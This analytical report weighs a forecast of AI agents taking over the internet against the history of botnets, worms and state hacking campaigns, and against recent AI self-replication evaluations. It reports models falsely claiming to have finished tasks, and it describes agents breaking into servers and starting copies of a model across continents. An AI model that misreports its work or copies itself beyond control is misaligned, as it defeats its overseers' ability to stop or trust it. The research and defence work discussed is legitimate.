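A month later someone used a copy of Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of popular websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix or Twitter. The attacker was probably aiming at Sony's PlayStation service, since the same commands also targeted its servers. Elie Bursztein, one of the researchers, calls the famous sites "spectacular collateral damage to a war between gamers" (Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*). A botnet's operator can therefore disrupt a large part of the web without meaning to, much as Pakistan Telecom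 did with a false route in 2008.

### What the figure of 600,000 counts

The measurements suggest that default passwords alone accounted for only about half of Mirai's peak of about 600,000 devices. The peak came at the end of November 2016, just after a new version of Mirai began exploiting a flaw in home routers. It is still often cited as proof of what default passwords can do, and Bursztein himself attributes it to them.

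That version knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. Its author, a 29-year-old British man, told a German court that he had never meant to break the routers and only wanted to control them quietly. Deutsche Telekom quickly updated its customers' routers remotely, and the number of infected devices fell again. An unknown or unrepaired flaw can enlarge a botnet very fast, but the gain may be brief if the company responsible for the devices can update them remotely.

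The counting method matters even more. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's pattern coming from 55.4 million different addresses. Home connections often change address, so one camera can appear many times. Adding up the addresses would have made the botnet look about 90 times its peak size. The researchers instead counted the devices active at the start of each hour.

### Rivals split the pool

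On 30 September 2016, one of Mirai's makers published its code on a hacking forum. Writing it had taken real programming skill, but now an amateur could run a copy. Researchers later found 33 groups of control servers with no overlap, though some probably had the same owner. Within a few weeks of the release, newer groups had overtaken the original botnet.

The operators also attacked each other. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers the researchers observed. Mirai removed competing programs from each device it entered. Like Carna's software, it vanished when the device restarted, so the device was soon available to whoever reached it first.

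Working harder on the software did not guarantee success. One group kept adding new passwords but ranked only 19th of the 33 by the researchers' measure of activity. The group that attacked Dyn ranked first, though it showed no sign of changing its software. Other botnets had probably already taken over most of the devices with factory passwords, so adding passwords to the list gained few new devices. An AI agent that could revise its methods every hour would face the same limit, unless it also found ways into devices that nobody else could enter.

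By the end of February 2017 Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. By then the FBI had traced its makers, who later pleaded guilty and agreed to help the authorities in return for lighter sentences. Their arrest did not take the published code out of circulation. In the third quarter of 2026, Mirai-type traffic still made up close to half the volume of the network-level attacks that Cloudflare (2026) blocked, and one such attack lasted more than two days.

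### Floods fifty times as large

Mirai's attack on Krebs's blog reached about 0.6 terabits per second. Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, blocked one of 5.6 terabits per second in early 2025 and one of 7.3 in May. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives the year's record as 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the Mirai attack. Cloudflare attributed the record attack, which came in November, to two related botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, according to The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026).

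Attack size grew fifty-fold, but the number of hijacked devices grew much less. Estimates of Aisuru's size in Cloudflare's report for the third quarter of 2025 ranged from 1 to 4 million devices, perhaps two to seven times Mirai's peak. Faster home broadband accounts for much of the remaining growth. Nokia (2026), which sells network equipment and attack protection, found that the average connection of a North American device in a botnet rose from 275 to 482 megabits per second in a single year. At the higher speed, about 65,000 devices sending at full capacity would match the record attack, so the size of an attack is a poor guide to how many devices the attacker controls.

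The methods of infection had also changed. Aisuru's operators kept looking for new flaws in the built-in software of routers and video recorders. Kimwolf, which appeared in October 2025, spread through "residential proxies", services that pass their customers' traffic through ordinary homes so that it seems to come from them. Some phone apps contain the proxy software, often without the user's knowledge, and some cheap streaming boxes have it installed at the factory. A flaw in the software let outsiders take over the devices. Nokia's *One year later* (2026), by its technology chief Craig Labovitz, says AI companies drive much of the demand for these proxies because they want to collect training data from websites that try to block them.

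Censys writes that the targets have changed since Mirai but the attacks have not become more sophisticated. This is true of many of Mirai's imitators, but the largest botnets of 2025 needed more than a list of factory passwords. Finding the flaws they exploited took professional skill, though copying the method afterwards took much less.

### "Now the concern is countries"

Labovitz warned in 2025 that "before the concern was websites; now the concern is countries". In *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, Jacobs also quotes Chris Formosa of Lumen, a large carrier, on ResHydra, a fraud network that Nokia estimates has compromised tens of millions of devices. Formosa thought a botnet that large could "do extreme damage to a country" if someone used it for attacks.

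The warning is plausible because a flood of traffic can now strain the internet providers that carry it as well as the website it targets. Akamai reports that the botnets of 2025 could significantly disrupt providers and their customers, and even overwhelm some cloud services built to absorb attacks. But Nokia, Lumen and Akamai all sell protection against attacks, so they may have an interest in stressing the danger, and a botnet that works for fraud may not work as well for attacks.

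A rival internet provider paid the British author of the Deutsche Telekom version $10,000 to attack Lonestar, one of Liberia's largest phone and internet companies. Lonestar suffered 616 attacks between October 2016 and February 2017. Some reports described the whole country losing its connection, but others disputed this, and Antonakakis and colleagues could not settle the question. Even in the worst account, Liberia lost service temporarily and nobody gained control of its networks.

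### Four botnets and three million devices

On 19 March 2026, US, German and Canadian authorities acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026) reports that the four had infected more than 3 million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. American officials seized internet domains and servers that the operators had used to send commands, while German and Canadian police pursued the operators.

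The suspects were again young. Krebs on Security (2026), the blog that Mirai had attacked ten years earlier, identified a 22-year-old Canadian as a core operator of Kimwolf and reported that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. In May the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man on charges of running the botnet.

Court documents attribute about 316,000 attack commands to the four botnets. Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. Even if every command had cost a victim $50,000, which is very unlikely, the total would be about $16 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions in Amodei's forecast.

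### What became of the freed devices

Seizing a botnet's control server leaves the devices it controlled open to being hijacked again. In August 2025 US authorities charged a 22-year-old from Oregon and shut down RapperBot, a botnet of hijacked video recorders. This left up to 95,000 devices without a controller. Damian Menscher, a Google engineer who had also worked on the Mirai study, said criminals raced to seize them "as fast as possible". The Aisuru botnet took more than a quarter of them. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* found that some of the devices were taking part in new attacks within days.

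Much the same happened after the March 2026 takedown. Kimwolf stayed down, but more than 20 smaller botnets replaced it and competed for the same devices. The proxy networks returned to their earlier size within weeks, as growth in Brazil made up for much of the decline in the United States. Only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers survived, but within four months the total was more than double its level before the takedown. Censys took those figures from a public database that anyone can contribute to, and cautions that they are more reliable for the direction of change than for exact numbers.

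According to Nokia, the number of devices taking part in attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million over the year to June 2026. Most of that year came before the takedown, although the rise is sometimes described as a consequence of it. The typical attack shrank from hundreds of thousands of devices to between 20,000 and 30,000. Splitting a botnet between rivals seems to reduce what each rival can do, even while the total number of devices grows.

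Cloudflare's figures are weak evidence that the seizures worked. Attacks above 1 terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter of 2026 to 251 in the third, and Cloudflare notes that this fall coincided with the police action. But Cloudflare counted 935 for the first half of the year, which leaves only 130 for the first quarter, so these attacks became about six times as common in the three months immediately after the takedown. Many of them may not have come from these botnets, since attackers were shifting to methods that bounce traffic off other people's servers.

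| Botnet | Least skill | Most devices at once | Time held | What ended or reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carna, 2012 | Amateur to get in, professional to run | 420,000 | 9 months | Its maker stopped |
| Original Mirai, 2016 | Amateur to get in, professional to build | 200,000–300,000 | About 2½ months in the lead | Rivals with copies of its code |
| All Mirai versions, 2016–17 | Amateur, once the code was public | 600,000 | Still in use in 2026 | A router update and action by internet providers |
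| RapperBot | Unclear | About 100,000 | At least 2021 to August 2025 | US authorities |
| Aisuru | Professional | 1–4 million | Since late 2024 | Police, but its servers returned |
| Kimwolf | Professional | Over 2 million, counted with Aisuru | 5 months | Police, with 20 or more successors |

### Three million out of billions

Computerworld gives 8.4 billion as the number of connected "things" in 2017, including cameras and routers but not ordinary computers. The number of connected devices in 2026 is certainly higher, so any percentage based on this figure overstates the attacker's share.

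On that basis, the 3 million devices in the four botnets were about 0.04% of the 8.4 billion total. Nokia's figure of 8 to 9 million attacking devices a day was about 0.1%, and many competing operators controlled them. A botnet of Android TV devices that Google told a US court it had dismantled in 2025 had more than 10 million, or about 0.12%. To control a tenth of the total, an attacker would need 840 million devices, 280 times as many as the four botnets combined.

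Nokia estimates that 100 to 200 million devices are open to the methods Kimwolf used. An operator who captured them all and kept out every rival would control at most 2.4% of the internet's devices. This suggests that the swarm in Amodei's forecast could not take over "the entire internet" just by scaling up what botnets already do. It would need new ways into the phones, computers and servers that make up much of the rest. Most of these have an owner or a manufacturer who installs updates.

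A botnet can disrupt more than its share of devices suggests. Labovitz thinks home devices running proxy software can together send about as much data as the world's largest networks. If he is right, someone with a fraction of 1% of devices could disrupt networks almost anywhere for a while, but would not control them.

### People still did the managing

Carna, Mirai and their successors were all launched attacks, in which the software found and entered devices without further human help. One of them broke into 11,000 cameras and routers in ten minutes, which no human could have done by hand.

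People did nearly everything else, including choosing the victims, renting the botnet to customers and writing new versions when something stopped working. Researchers found 24 versions of Mirai from the eight weeks before its code became public. Operators also had to replace each control server they lost. Lumen cut off more than 550 control servers belonging to Aisuru and Kimwolf within four months, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*, but both botnets were still working when the police stepped in.

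Nokia reported that in 2025 automation took over much of the coordination of botnet attacks, which could reach full strength in one to three minutes. The operators still chose the targets and decided who could buy access.

An AI agent could plausibly do the rest. It would have to run on a server elsewhere, because a camera cannot hold a large model. Police found the people behind Mirai and Kimwolf, but a botnet that an agent started on its own would have no operator to arrest, which would remove an important weakness. The agent would still need control servers, which authorities could seize or providers could block, and would still compete with dozens of criminal groups for the same devices. None of the botnets described here has had to survive without a person looking after it, so their history is weak evidence of how well an agent would cope.

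### Blocking by internet providers

The clearest successes against Mirai came from internet providers. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90% at Vietnam's VNPT and 80% at the Latin American provider Claro. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that these companies probably took action, though they could not confirm it. Ten of the internet's tens of thousands of networks held 44% of all infected devices, so a few providers could greatly reduce the total.

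Providers can also block the messages that tell a device what to attack. When one in Latin America first did this on 7 May 2026, the attack traffic leaving its network immediately fell by around a terabit per second. Another blocked about the same amount with some 200 filters on a single router. Both examples come from Nokia, which sells a product for this, but the drop in the first was sudden and large enough to be convincing.

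The devices remain infected, and attackers could control them again through a new server that isn't blocked, so the provider has to keep its blocklist up to date. Providers have more reason to do this than they did in 2016, because floods of attack traffic from customers' homes can slow their own networks.

### Laws against default passwords

Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has barred companies from selling consumer devices with a shared default password. Each device must have a unique password or let the buyer choose one. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires connected products to be secure when shipped and to receive security updates. Most of its requirements are due to take effect in December 2027. In the United States, a 2020 law sets standards only for devices the federal government buys, and the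 national labelling scheme for consumer products is voluntary.

A rule like Britain's would have stopped the original Mirai almost completely, because its list of 62 log-ins would have been useless if every device had a different password. The rule would have done little against Kimwolf, which did not depend on guessing passwords.

The British law covers only new products in one country, so the growth of botnets since 2024 does not show that it has failed. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of Mirai's devices in 2016. Manufacturers may decide to make one safer model for every market, which would extend the law's benefit to other countries.

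The effect will be slow in any case, because neither law changes the devices people already own. In 2026 Censys found 117,000 login pages for one common type of home router on the open internet, many with the default page title, but it did not test the passwords. A camera bought in Britain in 2023 may still have its original password in September 2027, when Amodei's forecast period ends.

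## Attacks on outdated and unpatched systems

A software flaw can let an intruder into a device without the password, however strong it is. The maker usually publishes a fix, but many owners install it late or never. Worms have spread through such flaws to almost every vulnerable machine within minutes. Government hackers have used these flaws more quietly, taking over modest numbers of routers and keeping their access for years.

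### Four worms

Before AI, worms came closest to being software that could take over the internet by itself. Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released one on 2 November 1988. It could enter a machine in several ways, including by guessing weak passwords. The well-known estimate that it reached a tenth of the internet began as a rough guess of 6,000 machines out of 60,000. Morris had made the worm copy itself too often, which slowed infected machines so much that their operators noticed. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes within about two days, while some sites disconnected from the network. Morris had no way to send the worm commands, so he never controlled the machines it reached.

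The SQL Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, used a single flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had published a fix about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It did not steal or delete anything, but its traffic overloaded networks, causing flight cancellations and cash machine failures. Many sites began filtering the traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections.

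Slammer's author made mistakes in the code for choosing random addresses, so each copy of the worm could search only part of the internet. The worm still spread almost everywhere because different copies searched different parts.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it used. Estimates of how many machines it infected range from a few million to more than 10 million. Its creators, who were clearly professionals, wanted a botnet, so they made each infected machine check a changing list of web addresses every day for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the lists and registered or blocked the addresses before the creators could use them. The creators then lengthened the list from 250 addresses a day to 50,000, and the coalition got internet registries around the world to help block those too. In April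 2009 the creators managed to install spam software and fake antivirus programs on some of the machines, but they never made much use of the rest. Many machines stayed infected for years.

WannaCry spread on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The US government blames North Korea for the attack, which used an exploit from the American hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers had published. Marcus Hutchins estimates on MalwareTech that the worm reached 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them, because he registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting anything. He did not know at the time that this would disable the ransomware. The attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms.

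| Worm | Least skill | When a fix came out | Machines reached | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Professional | Within about two days of release | About 6,000, a rough guess | University programmers' fixes, and disconnection |
| Slammer, 2003 | Professional | Six months before | At least 75,000, over 90% of those vulnerable | It ran out of machines, then filters cut its traffic |
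| Conficker, 2008 | Professional | One month before | Several million, share unknown | A coalition blocked its orders |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Professional, with a stolen state tool | Two months before | 3–16 million, share unknown | One researcher disabled the ransomware |

All four attacks were carried out. Only Conficker came close to giving its creators lasting control of millions of machines, and defenders prevented most of that control without removing the worm from the infected machines.

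Slammer also bore out part of an earlier forecast about taking over the internet. In 2002 Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver had suggested that an attacker might do it in as little as 15 minutes, and some readers doubted them. Two weeks after Slammer, the columnist Bradner (2003) wrote that the three had been "more than vindicated". They were right about the speed, but Slammer infected less than 0.1% of the more than 100 million computers then online, and nobody controlled the infected ones. Amodei's forecast could come true in the same limited way, if an attack is as fast as he fears but reaches a far smaller part of the internet.

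### Why a worm stops growing

Moore and colleagues compare Slammer with a standard model of growth in a limited population, which can be written as

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

Here, I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and r is the initial rate at which each infected machine finds new victims. While I is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the number of infections doubles at regular intervals. Once 90% of the vulnerable machines are infected, the term is 0.1, because nine out of ten vulnerable machines the worm finds are already infected. Growth stops when I reaches N, however large r is.

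At its initial pace, doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It took longer partly because its own traffic clogged the networks. The 2001 worm Code Red took about 37 minutes to double but infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as Slammer. The size of an outbreak depends mainly on how many machines have the flaw, while speed mostly affects whether anyone can respond in time. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond quickly enough to fast worms, and that defences against them would have to be automatic.

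An attacker that adapts could raise N by moving on to another flaw after using up the first. To reach 840 million machines, a tenth of the connected devices counted in 2017, it would need about 11,000 flaws that each opened as many machines as the one Slammer used, or about 50 that each opened 16 million, the highest estimate for WannaCry. The true number would be higher, because many machines have more than one of these flaws and owners would be installing fixes in the meantime.

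Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of flaws, far more than fifty, but few flaws are as widespread as the one WannaCry exploited, and many do not let an outsider in unless the user does something first. Phones and Windows computers now install most updates automatically, so fewer of them would still be vulnerable two months after a fix. The weak point is equipment that cannot update itself or no longer gets updates.

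Conficker's developers adapted the worm by hand and needed weeks to produce each new version, which gave the coalition time to organise. An AI agent might revise a worm within hours, and a coalition that depends on registries in many countries would struggle to keep up. Defenders would then have to rely more on measures that need no negotiation, such as automatic updates.

### Volt Typhoon's borrowed routers

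Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, has kept adapting for years on a much smaller scale. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft discovered the group in May 2023 stealing data from critical infrastructure organisations in Guam, a US territory in the Pacific. The group hid the origin of its attacks by sending them through other people's home and small-office routers.

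According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the group controlled hundreds of such routers in the United States, the vast majority of them Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security fixes. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the hackers were preparing to harm American civilians in a conflict by breaking into communications, energy, transport and water systems. The group used the routers only to conceal this hacking, so a few hundred were enough.

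In December 2023 the FBI, acting under a court order, remotely deleted the malicious software from the routers and cut their connection to the botnet. A router became vulnerable to the same attack again if its owner restarted it without taking further steps.

The operation largely shut down the part of the botnet that carried stolen data. Another part, known as JDY, survived and searches the internet for systems that the hackers might be able to enter. Most of the addresses it examined belonged to the US military and associated organisations. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reports that JDY shrank to about 650 devices in January 2024 and has since grown to more than 1,500. It once consisted entirely of two models of Cisco router, but now includes equipment from at least six other manufacturers. After one manufacturer disclosed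 a new flaw, JDY immediately began looking for that manufacturer's equipment, before most owners could have installed the fix.

*China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes another network that researchers linked to a three-year operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure. Sources told DiMolfetta that it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

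Volt Typhoon's survival is good evidence that an attacker willing to change methods can outlast a police operation. JDY grew by fewer than 1,000 devices in more than two years, but that is poor evidence of how large an adaptive botnet could become. Its operators probably didn't want it to grow faster, since a small network attracts less attention.

Other Chinese networks are bigger. Raptor Train, managed by the Chinese company Integrity Technology Group, had infected more than 200,000 devices by 2024, about a third of Mirai's peak. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which Britain's NCSC issued with partners in nine other countries, says that most hacking groups linked to China now use networks like these. Several groups may share one network. An attack passes through several hijacked devices and usually leaves the network in the same region as its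 target, where it looks like ordinary local traffic.

The operators add new devices as owners patch or discard old ones, so lists of blocked addresses soon go out of date. Even if each router is easy to clean, the network lasts as long as its operators can replace devices faster than they lose them.

### Salt Typhoon inside the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon, another group linked to the Chinese state, targeted telecommunications companies. It broke into hundreds of companies, including AT&T and Verizon, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior US officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 American companies and reached 80 countries.

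The fullest public account is the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory issued with other US agencies and partners in 12 other countries. It dates the hackers' activity to at least 2021 and says they focus on the large backbone routers of major telecommunications companies and the routers that connect those companies to their customers. They often changed the routers' settings to keep their access. They also used trusted connections from one company's equipment to get into other networks.

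The agencies found that the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and had not seen them use any that were unknown to the maker. The flaws listed in the advisory became public between 2018 and 2024. These findings do not quite prove, as people often claim, that even the most serious espionage needs only old flaws, because the agencies also describe how the hackers got in as "a critical information gap" in the same advisory. Investigators cannot rule out an unknown flaw in a break-in they have not been able to reconstruct. A flaw that was old in August 2025 may also have been fairly new when the hackers first used it.

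Salt Typhoon probably comes closer than any botnet or route hijack to lasting control over a large amount of traffic, even though it compromised relatively few devices. A backbone router can carry the traffic of a huge number of customers, so a few such routers may matter more than a hundred thousand cameras. The hackers used their access to copy information, and there is no public estimate of how much traffic they could have stopped or diverted. But an attacker who wanted disruption could do great harm with the same access, and Amodei's critics have said little about this possibility.

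Someone with physical access to a compromised machine could still cut the intruders off from it. T-Mobile's security chief, Jeff Simon, spent months in 2024 looking for suspicious activity on the company's network. When his team found the compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, he and three colleagues cut its cable. SC Media reports that T-Mobile had caught the intrusion early and largely avoided a wider breach. An AI agent would have lost its access to that system in the same way. However, finding the intruder took months, even at a large company with its own security staff.

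*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government was warned four years before the hack that weak security in the country's telecommunications networks had created a "perilous" situation.

### A flaw from 2018 and a Russian spy agency

Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), has broken into network equipment for more than a decade. In August 2025 IC3 warned that the unit was exploiting a flaw in old Cisco equipment. Over the previous year, the unit had copied the settings of thousands of devices belonging to American organisations in critical infrastructure. On some devices it changed the settings to give itself access, then explored the victims' networks and showed an interest in industrial control systems.

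Cisco published a fix for the flaw in 2018. Cisco Talos, the company's security research team, has seen the Russian hackers exploit it since at least 2021, often on equipment that Cisco no longer supported. The hackers probably used their own software to automate the break-ins. They chose organisations that mattered to the Russian government, mostly in telecommunications, higher education and manufacturing, and stepped up their attacks on Ukraine when the war began. In some networks they kept their access undetected for several years.

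Much of what they took had no immediate use. Researchers at Cisco Talos, quoted in Reuters' *FBI warns of Russian hacks targeting US critical infrastructure* (2025), think the unit collects device settings in bulk so that it can use them later as Russia's goals change. NSA (2026) reported in July that the unit was still getting into vulnerable and poorly configured networks in the defence, energy, finance and healthcare sectors, among others. Most of the agency's advice was basic, such as using strong passwords and installing updates.

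According to the Justice Department, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into routers first and chose whom to spy on afterward. Since at least 2024, the unit had used known flaws to steal the passwords of thousands of TP-Link routers around the world, with little regard for who owned them. It changed the settings on many of them so that requests for website addresses went to servers it controlled. Software then picked out the requests of interest. For selected victims, the servers answered with the address of a fake version of a real service, such as Microsoft's webmail, and the unit collected passwords and emails.

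In April 2026 the FBI announced that it had reset the affected routers in the United States, which were in more than 23 states. As in the MyEtherWallet theft of 2018, the attackers sent people to impostor sites by giving false answers to address lookups. In this case the answers came from the victims' own routers, so the attackers did not need a false route, which other networks could have rejected.

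The GRU campaign is the most relevant of these to a swarm of AI agents. Its operators seized whatever devices they could and relied largely on software to decide which were useful. The software filtered requests by rules, which does not require AI.

### What needed a state team

Breaking in was the easiest part of all these campaigns. The attackers relied heavily on publicly known flaws, and for many of these flaws the maker had issued a fix or the owner could have replaced the device. A professional could have broken in the same way, and an amateur using someone else's tool might have been able to exploit the oldest flaws.

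The attackers needed more skill to keep their access. The FSB unit installed its own software on some routers, and this software kept working after a restart, whereas Mirai and Carna lost a device every time it restarted. The Chinese groups built networks to hide their location and rebuilt them when the authorities took them down. They also had to know which of thousands of networks was worth the effort, and needed people who could interpret what they stole. A list of phone calls by senior officials is valuable to an intelligence service, but most criminals would not know how to use it.

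Governments do not have to train all these people themselves. The NSA advisory links Salt Typhoon's activity to at least three Chinese companies that sell services to the country's military and intelligence agencies, and Integrity Technology Group ran Raptor Train as a business. Much of a state's apparent skill is therefore bought from professionals. The state itself contributes money, patience and protection from foreign police. Because of that protection, American authorities could only clean up after Volt Typhoon, whereas they could arrest Mirai's makers.

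A swarm whose only goal was to hold on to devices could do without the intelligence analysts. It would still have to stay hidden, which conflicts with seizing a large share of the internet. The small JDY network has lasted for years. Raptor Train, with more than 200,000 devices, was large enough to become a target for the FBI, which disrupted it in September 2024. None of the state teams appears to have tried to be both very large and secret, so their success at staying hidden is weak evidence that a very large botnet could do the same.

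Ciaran Martin complained that Amodei had not explained how a botnet would persist or escape the police. Volt Typhoon has done both with old routers. This weakens Martin's objection, although Volt Typhoon had human operators in a country that shelters them.

### Why old equipment is replaced slowly

Nobody knows how many unsupported devices are online. The totals from the campaigns above give only a minimum, because they include only devices that attackers took over and investigators later found. Nokia's estimate that 100 to 200 million devices are vulnerable to Kimwolf's methods gives a better idea of the scale, but it includes devices that are still on sale.

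Many owners could not say how many unsupported devices are on their own networks. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) advises organisations to search actively for equipment missing from their records. When a manufacturer ends support for a device, it also stops monitoring that device for defects, so even a careful owner may not hear about a new flaw.

The US directive of February 2026 therefore first gave civilian agencies three months to list the affected devices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. The replacement deadline is February 2027 for devices whose support had already ended and August 2027 for the rest. These dates fall just before the start and end of Amodei's forecast period.

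The directive also covers network equipment that contractors manage for agencies and services that other companies host for them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*. But agencies are allowed to delay an update that would interfere with a critical function. The exception is reasonable, because a failed update to a firewall can cut off everything behind it, but it also means that some of the most important systems may be among the last to be updated.

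An organisation that cannot replace a device immediately can install the last update the manufacturer issued. This fixes the flaws known at that time and would have stopped some of the attacks described here, but it does not fix flaws that researchers or AI models find later. Unsupported equipment therefore becomes more dangerous as AI gets better at finding flaws.

Outdated home routers are even harder to deal with because no agency can order their owners to replace them. After cleaning the routers Volt Typhoon had hijacked, the FBI tried to notify every owner, asking internet providers to pass the message on when it had no contact details. The Justice Department strongly encouraged owners to buy new routers and warned that the cleaned ones were still vulnerable to Volt Typhoon and other attackers. Most of the routers still worked, so their owners had little reason to replace them quickly.

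## Tests of AI agents that copy themselves, and the computing power they need

WannaCry and the worms before it spread by themselves but could not change their methods, while Volt Typhoon's operators changed theirs by hand for years. An AI agent that copied itself from machine to machine might be able to spread by itself and also change its methods. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how close AI models had come to doing this.

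In all these tests, people told the agents to copy themselves, so no agent started an attack on its own. Researchers also made the targets easy by planting flaws or leaving access open, and nobody was defending the machines.

### Copying a model without breaking in

Developers usually describe a model's size by its number of parameters, which are essentially its weights. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, had copied itself in 70% of trials. Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that the agent already had access to the computer it was copying itself to. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could install a working AI model, a routine job for a human technician, but not whether it could gain access to a computer in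 the first place.

*RepliBench*, released in 2025 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 20 groups of tasks covering four things an escaped model would have to do: get hold of its own weights, install itself on new machines, find the money or computing power to run there, and stay there without people regaining control.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of them when the institute used the hardest versions. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so a model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts would still score above 50% if its attempts were independent.

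In tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, models did well at using cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to steal model weights protected by realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. Some models skipped steps that seemed unethical or claimed to have finished tasks they had never started, so the scores may understate their abilities.

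*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews such studies. It rated the Fudan work "weakly plausible" and RepliBench "weakly implausible" as evidence that models can replicate on their own. The two studies conflict less than these ratings suggest, since the Fudan work tested a few whole scenarios and RepliBench tested many parts of the process separately. Neither study had an agent keep replicating for long against realistic obstacles.

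RepliBench's reassuring result also depends on how the agent tries to copy itself. Two of the hardest obstacles in RepliBench are stealing the model's weights and passing an identity check to rent a server. An open-weight model that can hack mostly avoids both, because its weights are already public and it can break into a server instead of renting one.

### Three copies on three continents

Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues work, added the break-in in May 2026. The agent received a single instruction to get into a server and install a working model there, along with the software that turns a model into an agent. Each target ran a web application with one easy-to-exploit flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

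| Model carrying out the attack | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
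| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6% to 81% in less than a year, which attracted the most attention, came almost entirely from improvement in installing software. Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it usually failed afterwards, when it had to transfer the model and get it working. The targets were too easy to reveal much progress in hacking.

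The Claude and GPT models also did not copy themselves. Their weights stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead. An agent that does this has not escaped, but it has set up another agent that the original agent's developer cannot switch off. The new agent would carry the same instructions and would probably be less capable. A swarm inside an AI company could spread this way without stealing its own weights.

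Qwen3.6-27B copied itself three times in a row. The researchers set up servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, started the model on the Canadian one, then left it alone. It broke into the American server and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next copy to the Indian one, each time through a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

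So a copy can do what the original did, an ability that any self-spreading agent needs. The chain is weaker evidence of how often such copying would succeed. In a larger series with the 122-billion-parameter model, 19% of runs succeeded against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. An agent that made one attempt at each target would succeed at all three about once in a thousand times, although an agent outside a laboratory could keep trying.

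Air and colleagues list other ways their test was easier than real life. They told the agent which server to attack. The targets had no intrusion detection, and each web application held login details for the server underneath it, which real ones rarely do. Every target also had a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip most AI models run on, with enough memory for the model. They think an agent on the real internet would mainly struggle to find GPU servers it could both reach and break into, which they did not test.

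Outside experts were not very impressed by the hacking. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that the mechanism was "very familiar to anyone who has studied malware in depth". Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "a worm with a planner attached".

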